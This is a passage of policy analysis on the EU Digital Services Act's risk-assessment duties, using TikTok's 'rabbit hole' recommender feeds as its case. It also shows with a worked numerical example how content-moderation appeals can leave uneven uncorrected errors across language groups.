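Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms and search engines to look for harms without waiting for complaints. Under Article 34, they must assess their systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to the risks, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires them to address the risks they find with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include testing and changing their recommender systems.

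Eder explains that this moves responsibility away from individuals. Under these articles, people shouldn't have to investigate their own feeds, just as they don't have to test their own food or medicines for safety. The duties also cover harms to elections or public health, which may affect people who have never used the platform and so have no decision to appeal.

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok recognised that "Concentrated Content" can harm people through repetition even when each video follows the rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). But it provided little evidence about how often this happens or whether its safeguards work.

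| Question | What TikTok reported | What Isola found missing |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the risk? | One rating for all "Online Engagement Risks": medium-high before safeguards and medium after them | A clear account of how often similar videos follow a first viewing |
| What does dispersion do? | It avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes | How much repetition it allows |
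| Do the safeguards work? | Removals of videos that broke rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, and how many people used certain controls | Whether people saw fewer similar videos afterwards |

The number of forbidden videos TikTok removes is especially weak evidence of whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows.

### Can risk assessment become paperwork?

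Isola's analysis supports the criticism that companies can also reduce assessments of the whole system to a show of compliance. Klonick makes this criticism of Douek's own proposals, which include yearly moderation plans, compliance reports and audits. She cites Ethan Bernstein's finding that watching factory workers more closely could lead them to become more skilled at hiding what they were doing. A platform could likewise write a longer report each year without changing its feed, and auditors who accept its definitions might not notice.

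Written assessments still have some value, because they commit a company to claims that a regulator can test. TikTok can hardly claim it overlooked the risk of repetition, since it described that risk in its own report. The Commission also compared the safeguards with what the feed did, which is the right check on a report that contains only ratings and descriptions.

This check has been slow. The Commission opened its investigation more than two years ago, according to Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026). In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the finding on these feeds as the fifth preliminary finding in the proceedings, and complains that TikTok has so far avoided far-reaching consequences although the Commission could already step in. The DSA allows interim measures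 when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. Using them before TikTok has fully answered the evidence would reduce the company's procedural protection, so the Commission would need to show why waiting was dangerous.

A better risk report would give results. For example, a platform could use test accounts to watch 20 videos about sadness, then count similar videos among each account's next 500 recommendations. The figures here are invented, but it might report that these videos made up less than 10% of recommendations for most accounts and more than half for 1% of them. It could then tap "not interested" and report that the share fell from 30% to 8% the next day but was back at 25% a week later. These results would show readers that the control wears off and that a small group needs more protection.

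Control groups can also help a platform test whether a safeguard works, but Nasca's case shows why such experiments need rules. A platform could keep minors out of any group without a safety feature. For adults, it could ask for consent and restore the safeguard as soon as harmful themes passed a preset limit. Someone outside the product team should have the power to stop the experiment.

### Who appeals, and who doesn't

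Even when people can contest a decision, the remedies help some more than others. Douek cites figures showing that Meta's Oversight Board received about 20 appeals from people whose own content Facebook had removed for each appeal from someone who wanted another person's post taken down. People care more about their own posts, so the ratio doesn't show that Facebook is 20 times more likely to be wrong when it removes a post than when it leaves one up. A platform that learned mainly from appeals would hear far too little from people harmed by others' posts.

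Differences between groups of authors can have a similar effect. Suppose a platform wrongly demotes 1,000 posts in its main language and 1,000 in a smaller one. In the main language, 20% of the authors appeal, but only 5% do in the smaller one, perhaps because the platform translated the appeal form badly. Reviewers treat everyone alike and restore 80% of the appealed posts in each language.

| | Main language | Smaller language |
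|---|---|---|
| Wrongly demoted posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 50 |
| Posts restored | 160 | 40 |
| Mistakes that remain | 840 | 960 |

The platform began with equal numbers of mistakes, and its even-handed appeals process made them unequal. If engineers then retrained the classifier on the restored posts, 80% of the new examples would be in the main language, so the gap might grow.

Appeals can also add mistakes. Psyche gives the example of wealthy parents who persuade a fallible reviewer to raise low grades that their children deserved. Similarly, if 3,000 authors whose posts did break the rules also appealed, and reviewers wrongly restored 10% of those posts, the reviewers would make 300 new mistakes while correcting 200.

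A platform could review a random sample of demotions in each language, including those that nobody contested. When an appeal reveals a fault in the classifier, the platform should also find and restore similar posts whose authors didn't appeal. The aim should be similar rates of uncorrected mistakes across groups, even if some groups appeal more often than others. Making it harder to appeal would be a poor way to achieve this, because authors who lack time or confidence would probably give up first.

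Viewers in a rabbit hole may be especially unlikely to seek help. The feed may have changed too gradually for them to notice, and someone who feels hopeless may not look for a settings page. Even a "not interested" button that works well protects only the people who use it. A default limit on repetition would protect the others too, and adults who wanted more repetition could turn it off. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, also relies on a default. Martin reports that it would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, so a child wouldn't have to complain first.
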